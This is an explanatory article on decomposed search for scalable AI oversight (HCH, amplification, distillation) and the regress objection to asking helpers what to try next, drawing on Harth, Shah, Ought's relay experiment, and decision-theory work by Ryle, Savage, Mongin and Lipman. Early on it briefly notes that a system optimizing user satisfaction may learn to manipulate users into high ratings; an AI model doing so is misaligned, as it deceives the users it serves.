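# Asking "What Should I Try Next?" in Decomposed Search: The Regress Objection and Its Replies

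## Decomposed search and the question of what to try next

Decomposed search is a way of searching for a solution to a problem by splitting it into subquestions and giving each one to a separate worker, either a person or an AI model, who has limited time and sees only part of the problem. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the 2010s because they wanted humans to be able to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for any one person to check. The method depends on someone picking good subquestions, but on a hard problem, perhaps nobody knows which ones are good. A worker who doesn't know which to pick can ask a helper, "What should I try next?" The regress objection is, roughly, that answering this question takes another open-ended search, so asking it only moves the difficulty.

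### Why anyone splits the problem

To train a machine learning system, developers need some signal of how well it is doing. A program can compute this signal from the rules in the game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these jobs or reliably judge someone else's attempt at them. The economy's performance would eventually show how well a policy worked, but a signal that takes years to arrive is hard to learn from. Developers therefore tend to use a substitute that is easy to measure, such as user-reported satisfaction, but a system that optimizes hard for it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

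One proposed solution is to split the task into smaller questions. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, explained this in a talk using the example of a patient deciding whether to get laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. If the patient receives two plausible answers, they can't tell which is better. But they can check an answer to "which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss?" by reading the posts. If the original question can be split into questions the patient can check, the patient can reward good answers to it without knowing much about eyes.

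AI safety researchers are still considering decomposition. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine plans for AI agents to take over more and more of the research into making AI safe. They argue that much of this research has no clear standard of success and that people make systematic errors when judging it. They discuss two leading candidates for training agents to do such work reliably. One is to supervise the agents better, for example by splitting the tasks into easier ones, and the other is to train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. They doubt that existing supervision schemes are good enough, because none has a good method for combining pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls task decomposition a core strategy for "scalable oversight",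 the supervision of AI systems by less capable people, and adds that empirical tests of the best-known oversight frameworks remain limited.

### HCH, amplification and distillation

The purest version of the idea is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) imagines a man named Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Nobody can build this, and Christiano offers it as an ideal for real systems to approximate. Vaniver, commenting on the post, gives a mathematical example. Hugh can't prove a conjecture, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas (smaller statements to prove on the way), A, B and C, so he sends each to a copy of himself. The copy working on A is stuck too, and asks for lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac.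 The copy working on Aa sees a proof and returns it. The copy working on A combines the results it receives and reports to Hugh.

Amplification, the step that a real system could carry out, makes a stronger system by letting a person or model consult many copies of a weaker one. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a human expert H receives a question Q and picks a subquestion Q₁. A model X returns an answer A₁. H picks the next subquestion based on that answer, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a final answer A. Suppose Q asks for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. Without reading the document, H can ask copies of X for the main risks in each chapter, ask which of those would make each other worse, and then write a verdict. Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents the same idea as a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, and you can delegate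 up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself who work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, then 10,101 people spend about 2,500 hours on your question, though each has only fifteen minutes.

Deep trees need so many helpers that they are too slow to be practical. Distillation is meant to solve this by training a fast model to imitate the answers of the slow, amplified system. In the design document example, the developers keep the document, the question and H's final verdict, discard the chapter-by-chapter questions, and train X until it produces a similar verdict in one step. H then consults the improved X, which makes the amplified system a little better, and the developers repeat the cycle. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a human answering with access to a model M, and the developers repeatedly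 train M to imitate Amp(M). The trained model need not go through the human's steps internally, and may well come to treat the problem as a whole.

Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five toy tasks, among them finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Their model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, where direct training needed tens of millions of worked examples. These results are good for the training method but give very little evidence about the search for subquestions, because a hand-written algorithm did all the splitting. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. Another of the five tasks was to follow an item through up to 64 applications of the same reshuffling.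 For 64 reshuffles, the obvious split is to ask where the item is after 32, then where an item starting from there would be after 32 more.

### What one worker has to go on

How much such a tree can do depends a good deal on each worker's limits, most obviously time. Rafael Harth, another commenter under Christiano's post, points out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of human and thinking time. A third commenter, cousin_it, asked for the hardest problem that a tree with ten levels could solve if each person had one day and ten queries. Christiano guessed that such a tree might be able to get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. That tree holds about 1.1 billion person-days, or some three million years of thought. The reply he got was that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in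 calculus. Both remarks are intuitions, but they differ on a definite question, which is whether many workers together can have an understanding that no single worker has time to acquire.

Workers also have little context. A worker sees the question, and perhaps a few passages of a longer document, but not why somebody wanted to know. Ought describes the contributions as small and mostly context-free, from people who "don't know the big picture". Ought wants this because, as it explains in its tutorial for programmers, explicitly dividing the work into small tasks lets people supervise the steps of the reasoning and not only the final result. But a worker knows nothing of what the others have found unless somebody writes it into the question.

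That writing is itself a bottleneck. Someone who has spent a week on a problem has a sense of which approaches are nearly hopeless and which only look hopeless, but a helper gets only the part of this that fits into a text message. Some versions loosen the restriction with pointers, references to large stored objects that one worker can pass to another without copying them out (Christiano's guess about general relativity assumed them). Pointers help with long documents but not with a hunch that nobody has written down, because there is no stored object to refer to.

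Nothing in pure HCH forces the tree to stop. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result, as Vaniver remarks, is an infinite tower that never does any work. Christiano concedes that in cases like this his definition doesn't pick out a single answer. If every copy repeats the next copy's reply, the definition allows them all to answer "yes" or all to answer "no".

A budget prevents this. Suppose the worker at the top has B hours, and every worker must use at least one hour personally and divide no more than the remainder among helpers. Each helper then has a smaller budget than the worker who asked, and the whole tree can't contain more than B workers, because each uses at least one of the original B hours. With 100 hours, a chain of workers who only pass the question along ends after at most 100 workers, without an answer. The budget guarantees that the process is finite, but not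 that the workers use their hours well.

### When finding the split is most of the work

For some problems, the parts are obvious from the start. To multiply 347 by 26, one can multiply 347 by 20 and by 6 and add the results (6,940 + 2,082 = 9,022). If 347 times 6 is still too much for one worker, it can be split into 300 times 6, 40 times 6 and 7 times 6. The digits determine every subquestion, so a worker who knows the method never has to work out what to ask.

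In a well-known puzzle, two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to prove that 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can't cover the remaining 62. A short proof starts by asking how many squares of each colour are left. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. Nearly all the work is in thinking of the question about colours, because every step after it is easy. The obvious way to divide the puzzle among helpers is to give each a different placement of the first domino, and so on through a huge number of positions, but none of those helpers is likely to come across this proof.

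Vaniver's example of the conjecture doesn't show how to choose what to try next, because Hugh already knows which lemmas would be enough and the copies only have to prove them. Stuhlmüller is more candid about this choice in his talk. He shows how somebody who hasn't read an article about a wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp can judge between two rival answers about it. The first subquestion, which a person had to think of, asks for the best argument that one answer is better than the other. He says he isn't claiming it is the best thing to ask, but it was good enough for his purpose.

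The natural proposal is to let the tree help with that too. An object-level question is a question about the problem itself, such as "is this lemma true?" A meta-level question is a question about how to work on the problem, such as "which approach should I try next?" Harth's example is the choice of a Christmas present for a friend. "What are her hobbies?" and "what has she complained about lately?" are object-level questions, since they are about the friend. "What is the best way to think about which present to buy?" is a meta-level question. A useful reply might be to look for things that she likes but knows less about than you do, because otherwise you will probably buy something worse than she would have bought for herself. The reply names no present. It does change what the asker asks next, and a second helper can then go through her interests with that test in mind. (Harth himself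 sees no reason to expect an HCH tree to be able to answer the meta-level question.)

Christiano and colleagues also suggest, in a parenthesis, that once the model is very sophisticated, it might even take on the task of identifying a useful subquestion. A helper given this task has no more time than any other helper, and it knows which approaches have already failed only if the asker says so. Its advice may be hard to check, too. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research, including judging whether a direction is worth pursuing, among the important tasks that people supervise badly.

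### An example with 32 approaches

A small artificial example lets us count the time a meta-level question takes and the time it could save. A worker faces a problem with 32 possible approaches, exactly one of which works. Testing an approach takes one hour, and a successful test produces the solution. The approaches look equally promising at first, and a failed test shows only that the working approach is among the others. "Does approach 7 work?" is an object-level question, which the worker can answer with an hour of testing, while "Which approach should I test first?" is a meta-level question.

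Suppose that the worker asks nobody and tests the approaches in random order. The working approach is equally likely to come first, second, or anywhere up to thirty-second, so the average time to a solution, counting the successful hour, is

(1 + 2 + … + 32) / 32 = 33 / 2 = 16.5 hours.

An unlucky worker needs the full 32 hours. Sending all 32 approaches to separate helpers at once would cut the wait to one hour, but it would use 32 hours of work, and a budget limits hours of work.

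If a helper could instantly name the working approach with certainty, the worker would still spend one hour carrying it out. An answer to "what should I try next?" can therefore save at most 15.5 hours on average in this example, minus the time it takes to get the answer.

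## The regress objection, premise by premise

In the example with 32 approaches, a perfect answer to "which approach should I test first?" saves 15.5 hours on average if it takes no time to get. The regress objection gives reasons to doubt that any helper can supply such an answer in less time than it saves. Rafael Harth made the case at length in a series of essays. In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) says that he has just finished a master's degree and is working alone on a subject that Ought had studied for several years. At the end of the series, he tentatively concludes that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent, largely because its workers would get so little help in deciding what to ask.

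Harth doesn't number his premises. Set out in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. A worker who can't solve a problem directly has to choose an approach, which in decomposed search means choosing the next subquestion.
2. Choosing it well is an open-ended search.
3. That search is about as hard as the original problem.
4. The search needs an approach of its own, so somebody has to choose that too.
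5. No level is exempt. Whatever holds for the meta-level question also holds for the question of how to answer it, and so on upwards.

Harth argues for the first three premises but not the last two, which make the objection a regress. The closest he comes to those is describing someone who can't solve a subproblem, looks for a subproblem of that, and so on, but he never claims that the chain is endless.

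### Three versions of the objection

People can draw three different conclusions from this list, and a reply that defeats one of them may leave the others standing.

| Version | Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | The chain of meta-level questions never ends | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Difficulty | Asking the meta-level question saves nothing | 1, 2, 3 |
| Warrant | Nobody has justified the choice at which the chain stops | 1, 4, 5 |

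The termination version doesn't depend on how hard the choices are, because an endless chain of easy choices is still endless. But it needs a strict reading of premise 2, on which a worker must choose well before acting. That requirement doesn't follow even if choosing well takes a search. A worker who tests the 32 approaches in random order never starts the chain, and a budget ends it, though perhaps without an answer. So the termination version is a good objection to the rule "always ask before you act", but not to workers who sometimes act without asking.

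The difficulty version already applies at the first level. Suppose a helper needs 16.5 hours on average to identify the working approach, as long as random testing takes. The worker then spends another hour carrying it out, so asking takes an hour longer than random testing. This is true however the helper chose a way of working, so stopping the chain there doesn't remove the extra hour. But asking can still save time if the helper's task is only "about as hard" as the original. If the helper needed 12 hours, nearly three-quarters of the original effort, the total would be 13 hours, a saving of 3.5.

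The warrant version applies even to choices that take no time. Suppose the worker ends the chain with the rule "start with whatever is quickest to test". The rule may work well, but nobody has shown that it suits this problem, and anyone who tried would have to choose a way of judging rules, which would also need justification. If the worker only wants a proof of a lemma, the missing justification does little harm, because how the worker came to look for a proof doesn't affect whether it is correct. It matters more to an overseer who wants assurance that the tree didn't miss a better approach.

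### One hour against a hundred years

Harth supports premise 3 by comparing someone who thinks alone for a hundred years with someone who has an hour at the top of an HCH tree. Both split the problem into smaller ones and choose each new question in light of what they have learned so far, so decomposition can't be what separates them. Harth finds two differences. The lone thinker can switch between asking and answering millions of times, whereas the worker can do so only as often as an hour allows. The worker also has to put everything into text for helpers and gets only text back.

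In return, the worker receives finished answers, while the lone thinker may make only a few seconds' progress on each question. To compare the two, Harth needs to know how much each answer contributes to solving the problem. He first supposes that each answer covers a fixed share of the problem's difficulty. If the share were a tenth, ten questions would solve any problem, however hard.

He rejects this with three mathematical problems. The first is to write 1/(a + bi) as an ordinary complex number, and someone who asks how to make the denominator real has almost finished. The second is to prove that no operator T on seven-dimensional real space makes T² + T + I nilpotent. Asking what "nilpotent" means (some power of the operator is zero) is only a small step. The third is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and asking about the smallest proven gap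 between primes hardly helps.

These problems differ in difficulty, but the questions also differ in quality. For the operator problem, a better question is whether T must stretch some nonzero vector v by a real factor λ. In an odd number of dimensions it must. Then

(T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v, and λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾ > 0.

Each application of T² + T + I multiplies v by a positive number, so repeating it never gives zero, which completes the proof. So one good question can supply most of the solution to this problem too. Harth grants that the correct questions might get a worker to the solution, but he asks what a worker can expect from the questions they would actually think of. That is fair to ask, but it means the three problems don't show how much a well-chosen question helps.

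Harth prefers a model in which each answer adds a share c of current progress, on the grounds that people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. If progress starts at 1, then after t questions it is

f(t) = f(t − 1) + c · f(t − 1) = (1 + c)ᵗ.

With c = 0.5, a worker who asks 20 questions reaches 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. A lone thinker who gains a thousandth as much per question has c = 0.0005 and needs

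ln(3,325) / ln(1.0005) ≈ 16,200 questions

to get as far. At ten seconds each, that takes about 45 hours, so someone with a hundred years will go much further. The worker, however, has run out of questions. If solving the problem takes progress of 5,000, the worker fails even when every helper answers perfectly. Adding more layers of helpers doesn't change this, because the worker at the top still gets only 20 questions.

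Harth calls the model an approximation and says progress on real problems is much more uneven. But the model also depends heavily on c, which he doesn't measure. With c = 0.25, the worker's 20 questions give about 87, and with c = 1 they give more than a million. He also keeps c the same however good the helpers are.

Advice about what to ask is meant to raise c, so we can also use the model to calculate how good the advice has to be. Suppose the worker uses one of the 20 questions to get advice about the other 19. The worker breaks even if the advice raises c from 0.5 to about 0.532, and if it raises c to 0.6, progress reaches about 7,560. A worker who asks for advice before every object-level question can ask only ten object-level questions, and needs c = 1.25 to break even. So in Harth's own model, a little advice can be worth asking for even if it isn't very good, but constant advice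 has to be excellent. Whether helpers can give even slightly useful advice is outside the model, and Harth addresses that separately.

### Why a helper might have no good advice

Harth's main argument is that good questions depend on earlier answers. He imagines a chess player who asks how to deal with her opponent's bishop only after she has studied several lines of play and noticed that the bishop can trap her queen in most of them. He also imagines someone who tries to prove that there are infinitely many primes by assuming that there are finitely many and looking for a contradiction. After a while, this person sees that it is less confusing to ask how to construct a new prime from any finite set of primes. Harth infers that a helper can't find good questions by thinking about questions alone. The helper also has to answer some, which is much the same work as trying to solve the problem.

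The examples show only that a helper has to do some object-level work, not that it has to do as much as solving the problem takes. The chess player notices the bishop well before she knows the best move. In the domino puzzle, the question about colours doesn't depend on the answer to any earlier subquestion. Harth also argues about the difficulty of finding *perfect* questions, but a worker gains from any question sufficiently better than the one they would otherwise have asked.

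He offers his own experience as further evidence. When he started the series, he first asked what questions are about, and wrote a post called "Target systems". Another early post was "Dependency Graphs". Neither turned out to address a good subproblem, but he says he wouldn't have realised this without writing them. Within single posts, he regularly found that the question he was trying to answer made no sense, and started again.

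This is one person's recollection of one project, which may be an unusually favourable case for him because it consisted largely of finding the right concepts. He also doesn't say how he divided his time between choosing questions and answering them, which is what premise 3 is about. But his experience counts against having a worker ask for a complete plan at the start and then follow it. No adviser could have warned Harth off "Target systems" from the title, unless the adviser had already tried something like it.

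A worker could ask for advice again later, but Harth thinks this gets harder as the work goes on. At the start, "what is the best way to think about this?" is enough. Later, the worker has to ask for the best way to think about it given everything they have found so far, which someone has to write down and someone else has to read. Information also gets lost when helpers report back. A helper may discover something that matters more to the whole problem than the answer they were asked for, but leave it out because they don't know what the whole problem is. Harth says one of the central concepts of his series probably began as a footnote.

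Writing and reading do take effort, but how much depends on the design of the tree. Harth discusses strong HCH, in which a worker can return to the same helper and point one helper to another who already knows part of the problem. He concedes that this would help with missing context, but not with the other difficulties he raises. In such a tree, a worker can ask later meta-level questions of a helper who has followed the work from the beginning. That helper still has limited time, and the worker still has to put any hunches into words.

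Some hunches also rest on skills that a helper has no time to learn. Harth's *Intuition* (2020) discusses AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's example of the mathematician Ramanujan, who, when given a hard problem, would ask himself what form the answer should take, see that it should be a continued fraction, and then see which one. Harth calls a step like this a cognitive primitive, meaning a computation that a person's brain completes without revealing the steps. People usually acquire the impressive ones from years of examples, so a helper with an hour can't learn them. A tree made of copies of an expert starts with that expert's primitives but can't add many more.

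The Ramanujan example helps Harth's case against HCH but weakens the general regress objection. If Ramanujan could see at once what kind of answer to look for, then choosing an approach was not an open-ended search for him, and premise 2 fails. Whether premise 2 holds depends on who is choosing and what they have seen before.

### Getting stuck

Harth's last argument is that if people could always find a useful next subproblem within some fixed amount of time, nobody would ever get stuck. They could solve that subproblem or, if it was too hard, find a subproblem of it and continue. People do get stuck, so Harth concludes that finding the next subproblem can't always be done within a fixed amount of time. He adds that when he is stuck, he wants another angle on the problem rather than somebody to solve a subproblem for him, and he speculates that finding the split may be most of the work of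 solving a problem.

The argument works against a scheme that gives each worker a fixed time to choose, say an hour, and expects that to be enough for every problem. It doesn't show that the choice is as hard as the problem. Harth himself says that people who are stuck usually get unstuck eventually, so a larger budget might have covered the search in those cases. A stuck person is also working alone. If ten helpers each look for an angle, only one has to find a good one, although the worker also has to recognise it.

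### Asking everything at once

Shah agreed with most of Harth's conceptual points but objected to the exclusion of brute force, in which the tree tries every possible split. Shah thinks this may be unfair to HCH, since amplification aims to approximate a tree far larger than any human organisation. If every worker has two helpers and the tree is about a hundred levels deep, it contains around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, workers. Perfect distillation would need about 99 rounds to approximate it, because each round adds a level. Shah guesses imperfect distillation might need a hundred times as many. He doesn't expect reasoning on that scale to resemble one person's thinking, and finds methods closer to brute force much more plausible there.

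This reply attacks premise 1, because a tree that tries every approach doesn't have to choose one. But with ten plausible subquestions at each step, a 30-step solution has 10³⁰ possible sequences, enough to occupy all 10³⁰ workers in the tree. A 40-step solution would need ten billion such trees. Brute force also needs somebody to list the plausible subquestions and recognise a success. It would have worked on the 32 approaches but not on the domino puzzle, because a list of placements doesn't contain the question about colours.

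### A prediction about textbook exercises

Harth gave an 85% probability that Ought would not demonstrate something roughly equivalent to using a structure like strong HCH to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook, when each participant is new to the material and has at most 30 minutes. He thinks he would have said 50 to 60% before writing the series. He had no inside knowledge of Ought's work, and said a success would prove him wrong and be very good news.

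Shah replied that he didn't expect a small number of people to manage this without additional tricks either, and doubted that Ought did. As he recalled, Ought had talked from early on about ways to get larger trees, such as automating the splitting or caching strategies so that later workers could reuse them. Caching matters for the difficulty version because it spreads the time spent on a meta-level question over many problems. If a strategy takes 16.5 hours to find and then works on 100 problems, the search averages about ten minutes per problem. Shah also thought that Ought chose experiments whose success would support a case for safety, rather than ones whose failure would refute the idea.

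If people on both sides expect a failure, observing one should change few minds. Suppose, for illustration, that failure is 95% likely if Harth is right about HCH and 85% likely if he is wrong. A failure then multiplies the odds that he is right by 95/85, or about 1.1, whereas a success divides them by three.

### Ought's relay experiment

Two years before Harth began his series, Ought tried something similar with programmers. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both some mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a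 shared editor. The next player took over the document and editor for ten minutes, and so on until somebody computed the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a single player would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, and expected the relay to be much slower. The players put in 48 hours, or about 288 turns, an average of about 72 minutes per problem. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so many of the failed attempts got less time than a single player might have needed.

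The longest chain had 41 players and failed because of one wrong line of code. The players had made substantial progress, but none of them could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find the bug. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

One player later recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took the whole ten-minute turn. The player made the most progress when somebody had written down a next step that made sense on its own. For one problem about primes, the next step in the notes was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which the player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. In at least one document, players proposed setting turns aside for organising the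 notes.

A note that tells the next player to write a primality test answers the question "What should I try next?" The player's account therefore suggests that such answers can be very valuable, and that people with ten minutes can sometimes supply them. It also supports Harth's claim about context, since the notes became harder to use as they grew. It gives little support to premise 3, because nobody compared the time players took to find a good next step with the time that step saved.

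Shah had predicted much of this before anyone played. For one hard problem, he expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long as he would alone, because half-finished work is hard to explain, even to a copy of oneself. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes, work out the answer and explain the method to the rest. He later said he would have been significantly more optimistic with 30 minutes per player, the limit in Harth's prediction.

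The relay can't settle that prediction. Its players worked in a chain, whereas Harth's participants would form a tree and could send a helper one small question without the ten pages of notes. But relay players could all see the original problem and already knew how to program, while Harth's participants would be new to the material. Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare the players with people working alone, and they thought players might improve with practice. When asked what the experiment showed about the larger scientific question, the organiser said there wasn't much to conclude, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the failures.

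In 2019, Ought moved on to experiments with Mosaic, software for tree-shaped decompositions in which each participant sees only their own part of the task. In a comment on Ought's early work, Stuhlmüller said its experiments so far had been small and had used people who knew the research background. Ought had sketched a tree in which workers reason about how to proceed, but it still planned to build more complete trees of that kind.

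## The older problem of deciding how to decide

Philosophers and economists argued about this kind of regress decades before anyone proposed HCH. In their versions, one person has to act, but could first think about how to act, and before that could think about how to think about it. Because there is no tree of helpers, we can use the older arguments to examine the regress separately from the problems of helpers who lack context and hunches that nobody can put into writing.

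### Ryle and planning to plan

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that people act intelligently only if they have first planned intelligently what to do. Ryle pointed out that planning is itself an act that people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed intelligent planning beforehand, that planning would need its own intelligent planning, and so on without end, so nobody could ever start. Since people do act intelligently, Ryle concluded that the view is absurd.

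In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), the economist Philippe Mongin quotes this argument and rejects it. He thinks an infinite regress isn't an objection by itself. Game theorists, for example, often assume that players have common knowledge of the rules, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on forever. Mongin sees nothing absurd in that, and points out that an equivalent definition of common knowledge doesn't mention infinity. For decisions, he proposes that a regress is harmless if, from some level on, every higher level recommends the same decision, and vicious if the recommendations never settle.

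The test is useful, but common knowledge is a poor comparison for Ryle's planner. Players don't need a separate act for each level of knowing the rules, whereas the planner has to finish planning how to plan before planning. Elsewhere in the paper, Mongin suggests that infinitely many stages of reasoning could fit into a finite time if each stage were short enough. Suppose the planner acts at noon after 30 minutes of planning, preceded by 15 minutes of planning how to plan, 7.5 minutes of planning how to do that, and so on. Every stage falls after 11:00, but none of them comes first, so the planner still has no stage to start with.

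### Savage's digit of π

Expected utility theory tells people to choose the act with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a statistician who had helped found the modern theory, described a difficulty with it. Someone who had to bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. This is because the theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from mathematics the person already knows. Savage asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

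Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. A guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1, while computing the digit guarantees $10. Computing is therefore worth paying up to $9 for, and someone who would have to pay $20 for computer time should guess. But the person may not know the cost in advance, and estimating it also takes thought. The rule "think only when thinking is worth its cost" applies to that thought as well.

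The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year that Savage's problem was "entirely general", and had as much to do with logical consequence as with the digits of π. It arises in decomposed search because a worker who knows the axioms may still need weeks to find out whether a lemma follows from them, even though the answer doesn't depend on anything the worker could go out and observe.

### A firm that pays for its own calculations

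In economics, the problem came out of a dispute about how people and firms choose. Herbert Simon argued that finding the best option often takes too much effort, so people settle for one that is good enough. Economists who wanted to keep optimization in their models could answer that a sensible agent takes the effort of thinking into account and picks the best way of deciding. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, states the obvious worry about this answer. If agents choose actions imperfectly because doing better takes too much effort, why would they choose their ways of deciding perfectly?

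According to Mongin, Sidney Winter was the first to touch on this problem in a discussion of limited rationality when he wrote in 1975 about optimization that takes account of its own cost. Mongin and Bernard Walliser turned it into a formal argument in 1988, and Mongin's later paper has a simpler version about a firm.

The firm has to decide how much to produce at each wage rate. Let U(e, d) be its profit when the wage is e and output is d. At level 1, the firm looks for a rule r₁ that gives the most profitable output for every wage. But it has to pay programmers to work out the rule, also at wage e. At level 2, it therefore looks for the rule that maximizes

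U(e, r₁(e)) − C₁(e, r₁),

where C₁ is the cost of the programming. Choosing a rule at level 2 takes calculation too, and only level 3 counts what that costs. No level counts its own cost.

Mongin then assumes that a rule costs more to program the more different outputs it contains. Suppose the best output is 10 tonnes when wages are low and 6 tonnes when they are high. When wages are low, "always 10" gives the same output as the flexible rule "10 if low, 6 if high" but costs less, so the firm drops the flexible rule at level 2. But the level 2 rule has to pick "always 10" when wages are low and "always 6" when they are high. It therefore has two possible results and costs more than a rule with one, so the firm drops it at level 3, and the same happens at each higher level. Mongin shows that on this assumption the regress never settles at any wage, unless the best rule at level 1 was to produce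 the same amount whatever the wage.

This result is less alarming than it sounds. If "always 10" and "always 6" cost the same to program, the firm in the example makes 10 tonnes at low wages whichever level it consults. Only the method keeps changing, which doesn't matter to a manager who just wants to know how much to make. Mongin mentions a looser test of convergence that could be applied to the outputs, but he finds it less plausible than his own.

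Mongin says that the regress would change completely if the same wage didn't affect the costs at every level, and he calls his case an argument and "not, alas" an impossibility theorem. He also doesn't think it counts against every way of deciding. A firm could optimize up to some level and then accept whatever the level below recommends. Its decisions would settle at once, although he adds that such a routine may be grossly inefficient.

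### Lipman's gamble on a prime number

Lipman's paper opens with Savage's question and argues that a theory can account for the time and effort that thinking takes without falling into a regress. In his example, an agent can take $100 for certain or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can read the number and knows what "prime" means, so the best choice follows logically from what the agent knows, but the agent doesn't know which choice it is.

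Lipman first needs a way to describe this ignorance, because standard models of knowledge assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and lets the agent treat logically impossible states of the world as possible. The agent considers one state in which the number is prime and another in which it isn't, although one of them contradicts arithmetic. Thinking consists of finding contradictions and ruling out the states that contain them.

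Lipman gives no probabilities, but some made-up ones show what thinking might be worth here. If the agent considers both states equally likely, the gamble is worth $100 on average, the same as the certain payment. An agent who tested the number first would get $100 half of the time and $200 the other half, or $150 on average, so a test would be worth up to $50. Now suppose the agent remembers that large primes are rare. Only about one in 1,150 numbers with 500 digits is prime. If somebody picked the number at random, the gamble is worth about $199.83, and a test that would catch the rare prime is worth only about nine cents. A moment's recollection has made the long calculation nearly pointless. (If whoever offers the gamble may have picked a prime on purpose, the agent has something new to be unsure about.)

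Lipman builds the agent's options in stages. At stage 0, the set of options, D₀, contains only the two actions. A set of states, S₀, represents what the agent is unsure about, such as whether the number is prime. Stage 1 adds every procedure for thinking about S₀ before acting. A procedure begins with an action or a computation, and for each result of a computation it specifies another computation or an action. One procedure is to run a test on a calculator and then take whichever payment is larger. The two original actions stay in the set because the agent can always choose without thinking.

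Each new procedure brings uncertainty that S₀ needn't cover. The agent may not know how long the test takes or whether the calculator can handle 500 digits. Lipman puts this uncertainty into another set, S₁. The agent can think about S₁ too, for instance by buying a book of algorithms or learning a new programming language, so these options go into D₂. But the agent may not know whether the book has a suitable algorithm, which means a further set S₂. In general,

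Dₙ₊₁ = D(S₀ × S₁ × … × Sₙ),

where D(S) is the set of all procedures whose computations can draw on the uncertainty in S.

This is the regress, and it stops if some set of options O satisfies

O = D(U(O)),

where U(O) is the agent's uncertainty about the options in O. Such a set is a fixed point, meaning that going through the step again gives back the same set. Every way of reducing the uncertainty is already one of the options, and the model already describes the uncertainty about each of them. The agent hasn't become certain of anything, however. Lipman remarks that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

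### Why the numbered stages may not be enough

Collecting everything in D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on into a single set does not, in general, produce a fixed point. Every procedure in the collection comes from some numbered stage, so it can investigate uncertainty only up to that stage. But the agent could also follow a procedure that computes something about S₀, then something about S₁, then S₂, and continues through all of them. Each step of this procedure comes from some numbered stage, but no numbered stage contains the whole procedure, so the collection leaves it out.

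Even a procedure with only two steps can cause this trouble. If the first step is a computation with infinitely many possible results, the agent could decide to look at S₁ after the first possible result, S₂ after the second, and so on. Again, no numbered stage contains this procedure.

Lipman solves this by adding the missing procedures at a new stage after all the numbered ones, then adding the uncertainty about those procedures, and continuing through longer and longer infinite sequences. He proves that the process eventually reaches a stage that adds nothing, but the proof requires a limit on how many sets of uncertainty a single computation can use. Without a limit, every subset of the states would correspond to a computation that checks whether the true state is in it. A set always has more subsets than members, so the states could never cover the agent's uncertainty about all these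 computations. With the limit, the process reaches a stage late enough that the sets used by any one procedure all come from before some earlier stage. That procedure was already available, so nothing new appears. If each computation has finitely many possible results and uses finitely many sets, the first uncountable stage is late enough for this.

Lipman, as the modeller, runs through the infinite sequence because he wants a complete description of what the agent could do and how each option looks to the agent. The agent doesn't run through it, and may only be looking at the 500-digit number and wondering whether to switch on the calculator. Once Lipman has the description, he says, he can only assume that the agent takes whichever option looks best. An agent who saw one option as the best and chose another would be acting on a whim, which no theory could predict.

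### What the theorem leaves to someone who must act

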